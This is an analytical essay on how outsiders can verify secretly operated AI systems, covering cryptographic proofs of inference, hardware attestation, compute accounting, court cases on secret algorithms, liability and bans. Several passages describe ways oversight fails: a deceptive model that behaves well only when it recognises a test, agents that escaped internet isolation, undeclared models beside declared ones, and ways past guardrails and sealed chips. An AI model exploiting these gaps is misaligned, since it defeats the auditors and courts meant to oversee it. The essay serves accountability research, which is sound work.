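1. After entries close, the department numbers them and publishes a digest of the list. It also publishes a digest of its selection program together with a secret number R, which is 734.
2. Officials roll three ten-sided dice in public and get S = 512.
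3. The program adds R and S to get 1,246, divides by 20 and takes the remainder, 6. Entry 6 wins, and so does every twentieth entry after it, up to 986. That makes 50 winners.
4. The department publishes the program and R. Anyone can check them against the digest and repeat the draw.

If an official wants her cousin to win with entry 7, she needs R to be 735, but then the digest won't match. She couldn't have arranged this beforehand either, because she didn't know how the dice would fall. The department should also add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise anyone who knew the program could hash it with all 1,000 possible values of R and see which one matched.

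Dice alone would make a lottery fair. The secret number matters more at an airport, because a smuggler who knew that day's number could work out whether the guards would search him.

A welfare office could protect itself and its claimants by committing to its scoring model each January, publishing a digest that reveals nothing about the model. If a claimant sued in June, a judge could order the office to produce the model and check that it was the January version. But a commitment proves nothing if the operator never opens it, and it doesn't make a rule fair. The lottery program might consistently discard every entry from one country, and each applicant can confirm only that her own entry is on the list.

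### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to open the commitment. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of airport guards who always search people on a secret list and search everyone else with a probability of 5 per cent. The agency can prove to a traveller who is searched that it applied this rule correctly, without revealing whether she was on the list or chosen at random.

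A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, but the result itself may still reveal something. If one traveller in 1,000 is on the list, a traveller the guards search has about a 2 per cent chance of being on it, and a traveller they don't search knows she isn't on it.

A checker can verify some calculations without repeating them. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an operator claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take about 69 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 50 million. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2 billion, and C has even one wrong entry, the chance that the two sides still match is at most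 about one in 2 billion.

Proof systems for AI models extend this idea to every step of the computation. The operator commits to the model's weights and all intermediate values, then answers random questions about them. A hash of everything the operator has committed to so far generates the questions, so the operator can't choose them, and anyone can check the proof later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the operator masks its answers with random numbers.

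Such proofs have become much faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed a prover called DeepProve on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a new prover and compared it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the comparison is rough.

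| Prover | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small and Large | 0.12 and 0.77 billion | 104 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion of them active for each token | About 111 tokens a second, on one GPU |

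Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg puts the soundness error, roughly the chance that a cheating prover gets past a given step, at about one in 10³¹. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one discloses a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

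FlashProve does hide the weights, so it is more relevant to hidden systems. But under its default policy, each proof checks only one token of a reply. It doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose their words, and a reply the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

Both systems prove computations by an integer version of the model, because floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A company would have to use the integer version in its actual work for the proof to cover that work.

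In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the original model unchanged, recording its computation, and proving randomly chosen pieces of it. With the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the computation every time without failing the check. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the zero-knowledge property of its fastest version remains unproved.

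The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes only milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights.

In all of these schemes, the person checking normally sees the prompt and the reply, as a paying customer would. When a system is hidden, the public sees neither, but the operator can also commit to the inputs and outputs and prove a property of them. For example, the welfare office could commit to a month's claims and prove that changing the nationality on a claim never changes its score. Outsiders would learn this without learning anything about any claimant. The office would have to prove at least two runs of the model for every claim, which is probably practical for a small model.

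*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits of secret government records even when the rules for those records are also secret. The public could then confirm that officials followed a fixed rule, but could not tell whether the rule was one it would accept.

No proof can show that the numbers in a file match reality. If the office leaves 500 claims out of the file or enters false incomes, the proof still passes verification. Claimants could detect omissions if each received a receipt for checking that her own claim was in the committed file.

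### Sealed chips that report which program ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trusted execution environment can provide evidence of which program ran. When a program loads into this sealed environment, the hardware computes a digest of it. After the program has run, the hardware uses a key that stays inside it to sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains this digest and a digest of the input and output. An outsider who has the program's source code can compute the program's digest, compare it with the one in the attestation, and check the signature against the platform's certificate. Attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because it doesn't require proving every multiplication.

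*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test a secret model with secret questions. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test. The auditor then sends the encrypted test into the sealed environment, and the company sends its encrypted model. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with an attestation that ties the score to digests of the model and the test. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the auditor never sees the weights. A user can later receive an attestation that her reply came from the model with that score.

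Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from running the model on CPUs rather than GPUs, and they expect a version on GPUs with sealed environments to cost as little as five times the normal price. The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, so an audit of the compressed model only approximates an audit of the original.

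Jin and colleagues prove something narrower, that a particular safety filter (a "guardrail") checked an AI agent's reply. The filter is open source, while the agent's instructions stay private. In simulated attacks, the researchers changed the filter's code 10 times, and altered the attestation and the reply 100 times each. Verification caught every change. The sealed environment made the system 34 per cent slower on average. It also needed a larger rented computer, which cost 18.5 times as much as the cheapest suitable one, but still only 19 cents an hour. The agent's language model ran on another company's servers, so the attestation covered the filter and the code that called the model, but not the model itself.

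The next table summarises what each tool can establish.

| Tool | What it proves | Who can check it | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The operator used the rule it had fixed beforehand | Anyone who sees the opened file | The hash function; the completeness of the inputs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced an output, or has a stated property on committed inputs | Anyone with the digests and the proof | The cryptography; the checking software; the truth of the inputs |
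| Attestation | A particular program ran in a sealed environment | Anyone with the program's digest and the platform's certificate | The chip maker and sometimes the cloud company; the physical security of the chip; the truth of the inputs |

### A harmful model that runs exactly as declared

A company can cryptographically commit to a deceptive model, prove that this model produced every answer, and run it on perfectly secure hardware, and all the evidence would be valid. Valid proofs from harmful and harmless models can have identical distributions, because the proofs show only which model ran and that its arithmetic was correct. Kroll makes a related distinction between whether a system matches its specification and whether that specification is right for the job.

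Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. In their tests, one of the filters recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and a developer could present a valid attestation for each message it missed. A malicious developer can also study an open-source filter to find ways past it. An attested audit does better because it attaches a test result to the model, but a model that recognises the test can still behave well during it and badly afterwards. The digest shows only whether the company is still using the version that the auditor tested.

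An AI agent may become more dangerous even if its program doesn't change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from a technology company, points out that an agent can acquire new tools while its program, and therefore its digest, stays the same. For example, an agent with a certificate for writing code might add a web browser. Zhou would include a digest of the agent's tools in the certificate, so that any change to them would cancel the agent's permissions. When agents pass work to one another, one unverifiable agent also breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it. Verifying every agent would be demanding in a group like the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test.

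### An undeclared system beside the declared one

Suppose the welfare office proves every month that its declared model ignores nationality, but a second, undeclared model uses nationality to decide which claimants get a surprise home visit. The proofs are still true, but outsiders who rely on them may be more misled than if they had no proofs.

An operator needs a record of only one computation to prove that it ran a program, but it needs a complete account of every computer it could have used, including rented ones, to prove that it ran nothing else. A cryptographic proof can't supply that account, because nothing in the proof shows whether a machine was left out.

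The main proposal for proving such negative claims is to account for all of an operator's computing. According to Ansari, a design called FlexHEG would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with an additional processor, which would monitor the chip's instructions and data and count its operations. If the declared work accounted for every operation the chips had performed, they could not have been used for an undeclared model.

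The accounts would have to be very precise, because a method that can rule out secret training may still be useless for ruling out secret use of a finished model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ a year in total. If 1 per cent is unaccounted for, that leaves about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is an eighth of the 10²⁶ that California uses to define a frontier model, so the company couldn't have hidden a training run of that size. But using a finished model takes far less computing than training it. With the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 16 billion active parameters could produce about 400 trillion tokens within the same 1 per cent.

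The accounts also cover only registered chips, and the welfare office's second model could run on an ordinary computer that leaves no visible trace.

For some decisions, the law could require proof of a positive statement instead of the negative one. The city could make a suspension of payments invalid unless the letter comes with a proof that the declared model gave the claim a score above 70. An undeclared model could then no longer stop a payment directly, but it could still influence which claims officials looked at first or what information they entered.

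### When the chip maker or owner cannot be trusted

The person checking a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to trust the machine that produced it. Even a dishonest company running the prover on a sabotaged chip can't prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. But a sabotaged chip could leak the company's secrets, and the person checking must trust her own computer. Software errors are also a risk. According to Solberg, Anthropic has a machine-checked mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

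Attestation depends on trusting the hardware. Anyone with the platform's signing key could sign a false statement, so a government that could force a chip maker to cooperate might falsely certify its own systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that everyone can rely on the maker they trust. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because compromising any one of the chips is enough to expose the model and the test.

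An owner who is determined to cheat may be a greater problem. Sealed environments are sold mainly to customers who want protection from a cloud company or from other tenants. In oversight, the company that owns the chip is often the party under suspicion, and it can spend years studying the chip in its own laboratory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) excludes physical attacks from the threats its system is meant to defend against. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power use. Ansari lists several past attacks on Intel's sealed environments, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe.

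Ansari argues that hardware for oversight should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the seals used in nuclear inspections. A seal doesn't have to stop a government from opening a container if inspectors will notice that it was opened. The comparison is reasonable, but inspectors must then be able to visit the chips, so delegated observers are needed again.

### How close the tools are to use

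In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, mostly with training in mind. In September, Ansari rated another 20 for governing the use of finished models. The ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative".

| Mechanism | Hardware and training (April) | Use of finished models (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by sealed hardware | Requires R&D | Near-term |
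| Cryptographic proof | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Measuring computation | Requires R&D for meters on the chip | Currently deployable for providers' own usage records |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Not rated |

Attestation is harder for training partly because of scale. According to Ansari, sealed environments on GPUs could not yet cover many chips working together, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. On-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in the few companies that could install them.

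Proving a training run with cryptography is slow too. *VeriLoRA* (2025) needed between 122 and 249 seconds to prove fine-tuning computations on models with about 3 to 13 billion parameters, plus time for the commitments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to prove its checks on 512 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens of training one batch after another would take about 8,000 years, so inspectors would have to check samples. In one proposal that Ansari describes, chips regularly save digests of the model as it trains, and inspectors later replay selected parts of the run.

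In the September ratings for finished models, "near-term" means roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" means five to ten. Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs two months before Solberg's results and judged their overhead to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That judgement may already be too pessimistic for spot checks. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, an operator that proves one randomly chosen reply in 1,000 adds 5 per cent to its computation. The operator would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones to prove.

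The labels can also sound more reassuring than they should. "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, Ansari gives this rating to reports of a model's test results, although none of the providers that offer them signs the results cryptographically. Ansari found none of the September mechanisms adequate against a state that runs its own AI systems and has the resources to cheat. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment. A second person rated seven of the September mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

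### Hardware that hides a system from its overseers

Omega, a system built by Bodea and colleagues, runs AI agents in sealed environments on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The cloud company that owns the machines can't see an agent's instructions, model or data. Omega also blocks actions that break a written policy and keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter. A hospital could use it to analyse patient records on rented computers without showing the records to the cloud company.

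A fraudster could use it just as well. The agents' providers and users write the policies, so a user with bad intentions can choose a permissive one and has no reason to show anyone the log. As sealed computing spreads, cloud companies will more often be unable to tell outsiders what happened on their machines, though few cases will be as extreme as the agent whose owner destroyed the only key.

A legislature could require large sealed systems to include a monitoring program and to attest that it is running. The monitor's records could stay encrypted until a court ordered their release. But the operator would have to install the monitor before the system starts work, because otherwise a court that later learned of a problem might have no records to release.

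## Rules that work without watching the system

A monitoring program or a cryptographic proof helps outsiders only if the operator adopts it. Courts and legislatures also have rules that don't require anyone to look inside a system. A judge can decide against an operator that won't explain itself, a statute can make the operator pay for harm even if nobody proves carelessness, and a regulator can restrict what a system may do or ban it. Someone still has to observe something for these rules to work, but often much less than the system's outputs.

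### Who loses when nobody can tell

Suppose a claimant says that the welfare office's model broke the law, and the office keeps both the model and its scores secret. If the remaining evidence would look the same whether or not the model broke the law, the judge can't tell who is right, but she still has to decide the case. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. The office wins if the claimant must prove a breach, but if the office must prove compliance, it loses unless it produces some evidence.

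Suppose 100 offices face such claims and 10 of them are in breach. If claimants bear the burden of proof, all 10 breaches continue. If the burden is on the offices and they all stay silent, all 100 models have to stop, including the 90 lawful ones. But this rule gives lawful offices a reason to prove their compliance. If 80 of the 90 do so, perhaps by showing the model to a court-appointed expert, only 20 offices remain silent, and half of those are in breach. Economists call this unravelling, because each office that discloses makes the silence of the others look worse.

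A rule that makes developers prove compliance or give up the system works only if they can prove it and doing so costs less than giving up the system. A developer that doesn't understand its own model may be unable to prove compliance, even if it wants to.

### The Hague, Houston and Wisconsin

In practice, courts have not shifted the burden this cleanly. In the case reported in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), civil society groups challenged SyRI, a system that linked government records to find people worth investigating for fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing records. The government could keep a report on a flagged person for two years without telling them. It also kept the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, arguing that people would otherwise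 adjust their behaviour.

The claimants described SyRI as deep learning and data mining, while the state described it as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The court found that it could not assess the state's description because the state had given it nothing verifiable. Even so, it relied on ministers' statements to parliament to accept that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time.

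Secrecy weakened the state's case later, when the court weighed fighting fraud against the right to private life. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The court couldn't tell whether the safeguards removed that risk, so it held that the legislation was unlawful and had no binding effect.

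The judges objected to a secret model "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", and noted that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand. They did not forbid risk profiling, even when it is secret. They might have upheld the law if someone had properly inspected the system on the public's behalf.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned software that rated teachers by comparing their students' progress in tests with the state average. The school district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and a low score was an official reason not to renew a contract. SAS, which made the software, kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never checked the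 scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, although he had far more access than any teacher. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, so no teacher could verify her own without the data on all the others.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. In 1982 an appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case, because there is an accepted method for detecting cocaine but none for measuring a teacher's effectiveness. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. If secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

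The ruling was narrower than this sentence suggests. Smith only refused to throw out the teachers' procedural claim before trial. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The sides then settled. According to a press release from the teachers' union, AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

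The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret.

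The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, and that the sentencing judge had seen no more than he had. But correct answers don't show that COMPAS weighed them properly. The parties could not even agree on how COMPAS used gender. The court decided this point against Loomis, partly because he had to prove that the judge had relied on gender, so the secrecy hurt his case even though he had no power to end it. The court also turned down an offer from the maker of COMPAS to file a brief, and one justice complained about this in a separate opinion.

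The written warnings the court required do give judges useful information. They must mention, for example, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

| | SyRI | Houston | Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the affected person could check | Whether the register held a report on her, if she asked | Which students counted towards her score, and for how much of their teaching | His scores and his answers |
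| What the score could do | Lead to an investigation | Cost a teacher her job | Support a sentence that had other grounds |
| Who bore the cost of secrecy | The state | The school district | The defendant |
| Result | The legislation lost its effect | The claim survived, and the parties settled | The sentence stood, and later reports had to carry warnings |

The two American rulings are compatible in principle. Smith cited *Loomis* as a case about a score that did not determine the outcome. On this reading, due process forbids a secret score from deciding a case but allows it to inform the decision. However, outsiders can't easily see how much weight a score had. Houston also claimed that its scores were only one factor, but Smith disbelieved this because the district had written down its targets for removing teachers. In Wisconsin, the main evidence was the sentencing judge's statement that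 he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but scores are of little use if they never change a sentence, and when one does, the defendant needs to be able to check it.

In all three cases, the people who challenged the system in court knew about it. The Dutch parliament had passed a public law about SyRI, Houston's teachers received their ratings, and Loomis's scores were attached to his report. A rule about the burden of proof can't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

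### Spain orders the code opened

The most important recent ruling goes further than these because it opens the system. A Spanish government program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the Spanish transparency organisation Civio recounts how it revealed in 2019 that errors in the program were denying the discount to eligible people. Spain's freedom of information authority refused to release the source code, citing intellectual property and personal data, according to the FSFE (2026), a European free software group. A lower court also refused in 2024. It accepted a government report claiming that the code would help attackers mine cryptocurrency on government machines and even reach the tax agency's data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

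In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. Civio (2025) quotes the judges as writing that European legislation "rules out the concealment of source code as a general principle". By Civio's account, security and intellectual property no longer justify secrecy automatically. An agency could still refuse if it gave specific reasons, and Civio, which won the case, may be reading the ruling too broadly. Releasing source code also suits BOSCO better than it would suit most modern AI, because BOSCO applies fixed rules that people can read in its code. Rahwan's objection that source code reveals little about behaviour applies mainly to systems that learn.

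Civio needed seven years to win its case, and the program kept deciding applications in the meantime. By contrast, the NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes an American state court that barred any consequences for teachers until the state proved its scoring system reliable. The trial was repeatedly postponed, but the delay protected the teachers. The side that must act to change the default has a strong reason to hurry, so what happens while a case is pending may matter nearly as much as the final judgment.

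Someone also has to enforce the Spanish precedent. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests about algorithms in social security and public employment services, citing the judgment. Spanish law has also begun to cover private operators. According to Bonnet Parejo (2025), the National Court recognised in July 2025 that employers must provide information about the algorithms they use at work.

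A court can also discourage the use of an AI system by refusing to accept its output as evidence. Civio reports that Spain's police stopped using VeriPol, an AI tool for detecting false crime reports, because its results were not valid in judicial proceedings. To apply this kind of rule, a judge needs to know only that the evidence came from the system. The rule doesn't stop an officer from using the tool to decide whom to question and never mentioning it in court.

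### Penalties for breaches that people rarely detect

The threat of a penalty can influence an operator that nobody is watching, provided that somebody may find out later. The economist Gary Becker set out the logic in 1968. A rational operator that cares only about money will comply if

p × F ≥ G

where p is the probability that it has to pay, F is the penalty and G is what it gains from the breach. If the gain is $10 million and the probability is 0.5, the penalty must be at least $20 million. If the probability is only 0.01, which is more realistic for a well-hidden system, the penalty must be $1 billion.

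A company with $100 million in assets can't pay a $1 billion fine, so legal scholars call it judgment-proof. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs it $1 million on average, a tenth of the $10 million gain, and a larger fine doesn't change that. To deter it, the probability of detection has to rise to at least 10 per cent. A larger company can also become judgment-proof if it moves a risky system into a small subsidiary, or if the gain is big enough. For a gain of $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion.

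High penalties also make concealment more valuable. When the penalty is $1 billion, reducing the chance of detection from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the operator $5 million on average. The operator would spend up to that much on better secrecy, and the legislature would then need a $2 billion penalty to deter it as much as before. Prison sentences for executives avoid the problem of limited assets, but they give the executives even more reason to hide what happened.

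Becker's condition in this simple form assumes that courts never punish a compliant operator. If they do so with probability p₀, and punish one in breach with probability p₁, breaking the law adds only the difference to its expected costs:

(p₁ − p₀) × F ≥ G

If a court relies on evidence from outside the system, breaking a rule can raise an operator's chance of paying a penalty by no more than the total variation distance, which measures how much the evidence differs between violation and compliance. At a distance of 0.1, deterring a violation that gains the operator $10 million requires a penalty of at least $100 million. At a distance of 0, no penalty deters, because the operator is equally likely to pay whether or not it complies. Liability therefore can't replace evidence about a hidden system, but it can increase the deterrent effect of weak or late evidence.

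### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a victim has to show only that the system caused her harm. Under ordinary negligence law, she also has to show that the operator was careless, and the operator holds most of the evidence for that. Hugging Face, for example, could use strict liability to claim for its losses without finding out why OpenAI let its hacking tests continue. Strict liability also leaves the decision about how careful to be to the operator, who knows the most about the system. An operator that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that prevents $2 million of damage, even if no regulator has heard of it.

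This works well for an intrusion with an identifiable source and much less well for a stopped benefit payment, because the claimant would still have to show that the model, not a caseworker, caused her loss. If 10,000 people each lose $50, the operator has done $500,000 of damage, but hardly anyone will sue over $50 unless the law lets them sue together. Some wrongs, such as unlawfully reading someone's letters, may cause no loss that a court can measure.

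Strict liability can also discourage useful systems. A hospital that pays for every error a diagnostic tool makes, but receives only part of the benefit when the tool saves lives, might stop using it. Supporters can answer that society could subsidise the benefit, though governments find it easier to put a price on harm after a lawsuit than on benefits that nobody bills for.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes defects and causation somewhat easier to prove. It applies to software, including AI, that reaches the market or enters service after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered by a court, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive thus combines liability with a burden of proof that shifts to companies that withhold evidence. But it covers death, injury, damage to property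 and loss of data, so it would not compensate a claimant who lost only her housing benefit.

Compulsory insurance ensures that victims are compensated, up to the insured amount, even if the operator can't pay. Its effect on operators' behaviour depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose a careful company causes $5 million of harm a year on average, a careless one causes $50 million, and one company in ten is careless. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge every company about $9.5 million a year to break even. The careless company then pays $40.5 million less than the harm it causes, and would save nothing by becoming more careful.

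An insurer that inspects its customers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. The insurer then observes the company on the public's behalf, and has a better incentive than most assessors because its own money is at stake. But the company chooses its insurer and may look for the one that inspects least, and the public would see little more than a certificate. Insurers also price risk from records of past losses, which barely exist for hidden AI systems. One flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, the kind of risk insurers least want to cover.

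Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, the whole industry contributes to the cost of a major accident, and the law caps liability above that. Such a cap makes a dangerous industry insurable by leaving the public to bear part of the worst losses. Government inspectors could also enter the plants, so the Act is poor evidence that insurance works without inspection.

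### Limits on what a system may do

Liability works after the harm. A legislature can also limit in advance how much harm a hidden system is able to do.

A rule can reserve binding decisions for a named person. The welfare office's model might recommend a suspension, but the suspension would be void unless an official signed it. An outsider then needs to see only the signature, and a court knows whom to question. However, Green's evidence suggests that the official may sign whatever the model recommends.

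How often an official disagrees with a system gives some indication of whether she is exercising judgment. Under guidance quoted by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, corrections staff are expected to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. If an official has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting each recommendation, independently of the others, the chance that she accepts 50 in a row is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). A long run of agreement therefore needs an explanation, though the model may just be better than the guidance implies. Counting disagreements requires access to both the recommendations and the decisions, and an official who knows about the count can reject a few cases at random.

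Making decisions reversible helps when outsiders are slow to discover a breach. The law could require the welfare office to keep paying for two months while a claimant appeals. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to human officials when it held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before their payments ended. A claimant can use this right without knowing anything about the model, as long as a letter reaches her in time and says how to appeal.

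If the office wants to suspend 1,000 claims worth $1,000 a month each, and 300 of those claimants are honest, delaying the suspensions by two months pays $1.4 million to people who aren't entitled to it. The office may recover some of that money, whereas honest claimants who lose their homes because payments stopped may never get them back. For welfare payments, the delay therefore seems worthwhile. But an appeal can't make a stolen file secret again or bring back someone killed by a weapon, so such actions need a limit that applies before the system acts.

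A system without access to money, networks or weapons can do much less damage, whatever it computes. Under the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, a program receives only the permissions its task requires. Relying on the operator to apply this principle is risky. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from the internet, but they still reached Hugging Face.

Limits are more credible to outsiders when a third party enforces them. A bank can refuse to pay out more than $1,000 a day from an AI agent's account without knowing what the money is for or how the agent reasons. But the cap must apply to all of an operator's agents combined, because 1,200 agents with separate accounts could otherwise spend $1.2 million a day. The bank also has to know which accounts an AI controls, and an operator could hide this by putting an account in an employee's name.

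No third party controls a state's access to its own weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have strong reasons to keep that promise, but neither they nor the public can inspect the other side's command systems to confirm that it is being kept.

### Licences for computing

A regulator could also control the supply of computing power that large models need. Ansari gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power rather than data or algorithms: large training runs are detectable, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and calculations can be counted. A licensing authority could require permission to own or rent more than a set amount of computing power, without seeing what the applicant computes. It could also attach conditions to the licence, such as admitting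 embedded assessors.

Some of these rules would need only ordinary business records. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, add up the chip-hours each one buys, and issue warnings as a customer approaches the legal threshold. They wouldn't look at the customer's data or code. A more ambitious proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", combines chip registers, licences, and caps that stop a chip after a fixed number of operations, but the hardware to enforce such caps is still years away.

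A customer can get around a threshold by splitting its work between cloud companies. If it buys 2 × 10²⁵ operations from each of six companies, its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds California's threshold for a frontier model, but each company has sold it only a fifth of the threshold. Cloud companies could close this gap by reporting totals to a common regulator, unless some of them are in countries that don't take part. Evading the threshold this way also slows training when the run is split between distant sites.

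Existing computing thresholds depend heavily on trust in companies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Ansari finds that these rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them.

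Thresholds also go out of date. According to Ansari, the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years. A fixed threshold that covers only the largest models today would soon cover many ordinary ones. A developer can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. A licence on computing is a reasonable way to control who can train the most powerful models, but it does not protect against a benefits model that runs on an office server.

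### Banning what nobody can check

The strictest option is to prohibit uses of AI that no outsider can verify. A statute might bar anyone from using a system to take away a person's income, job or liberty unless an independent body can examine how the system does so. The AI Act's existing prohibitions instead cover particular practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whether or not anyone can inspect the system.

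A ban is simpler to enforce than a limit on wrongful suspensions in one respect, because the regulator has to find out only whether somebody is using the model, not how it behaves. A single employee, invoice or leaked email can prove that somebody is. But if the model is small and its few users keep quiet, its existence is what outsiders are least likely to discover.

The main argument against a ban is that it also stops systems that would have done good. Suppose a share s of hidden systems is unlawful, each unlawful one does harm h, and each lawful one brings a benefit b. A ban that everyone obeys does more good than harm if

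s × h > (1 − s) × b

If one system in ten is unlawful, banning them all does more good than harm only if the harm from each unlawful system is more than nine times the benefit of a lawful one. Evasion raises this threshold because lawful operators are more likely to obey. If all the lawful operators comply but half of the unlawful ones continue in secret, the harm must be more than 18 times the benefit. Such a threshold is hard to meet for a tool that sorts paperwork and easy to meet for one that could cause an irreversible disaster.

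The benefit also depends on what replaces the system. A caseworker who decides without a model may be slower and more prejudiced, and nobody can read her mind. But a court can question her under oath, and her mistakes don't automatically repeat across thousands of cases.

Some secrecy is legitimate. The Dutch government had a point when it said that fraudsters could adapt to published indicators, and an intelligence service can't publish its targets. A patient who asks an encrypted assistant about her illness may not want anyone else to read the conversation, including the company that runs the assistant. A ban on every system that outsiders can't observe would forbid the systems in all three cases. A narrower ban could exempt assistants that only advise their own users and secret government systems that a body like the Dutch intelligence review committee can search.

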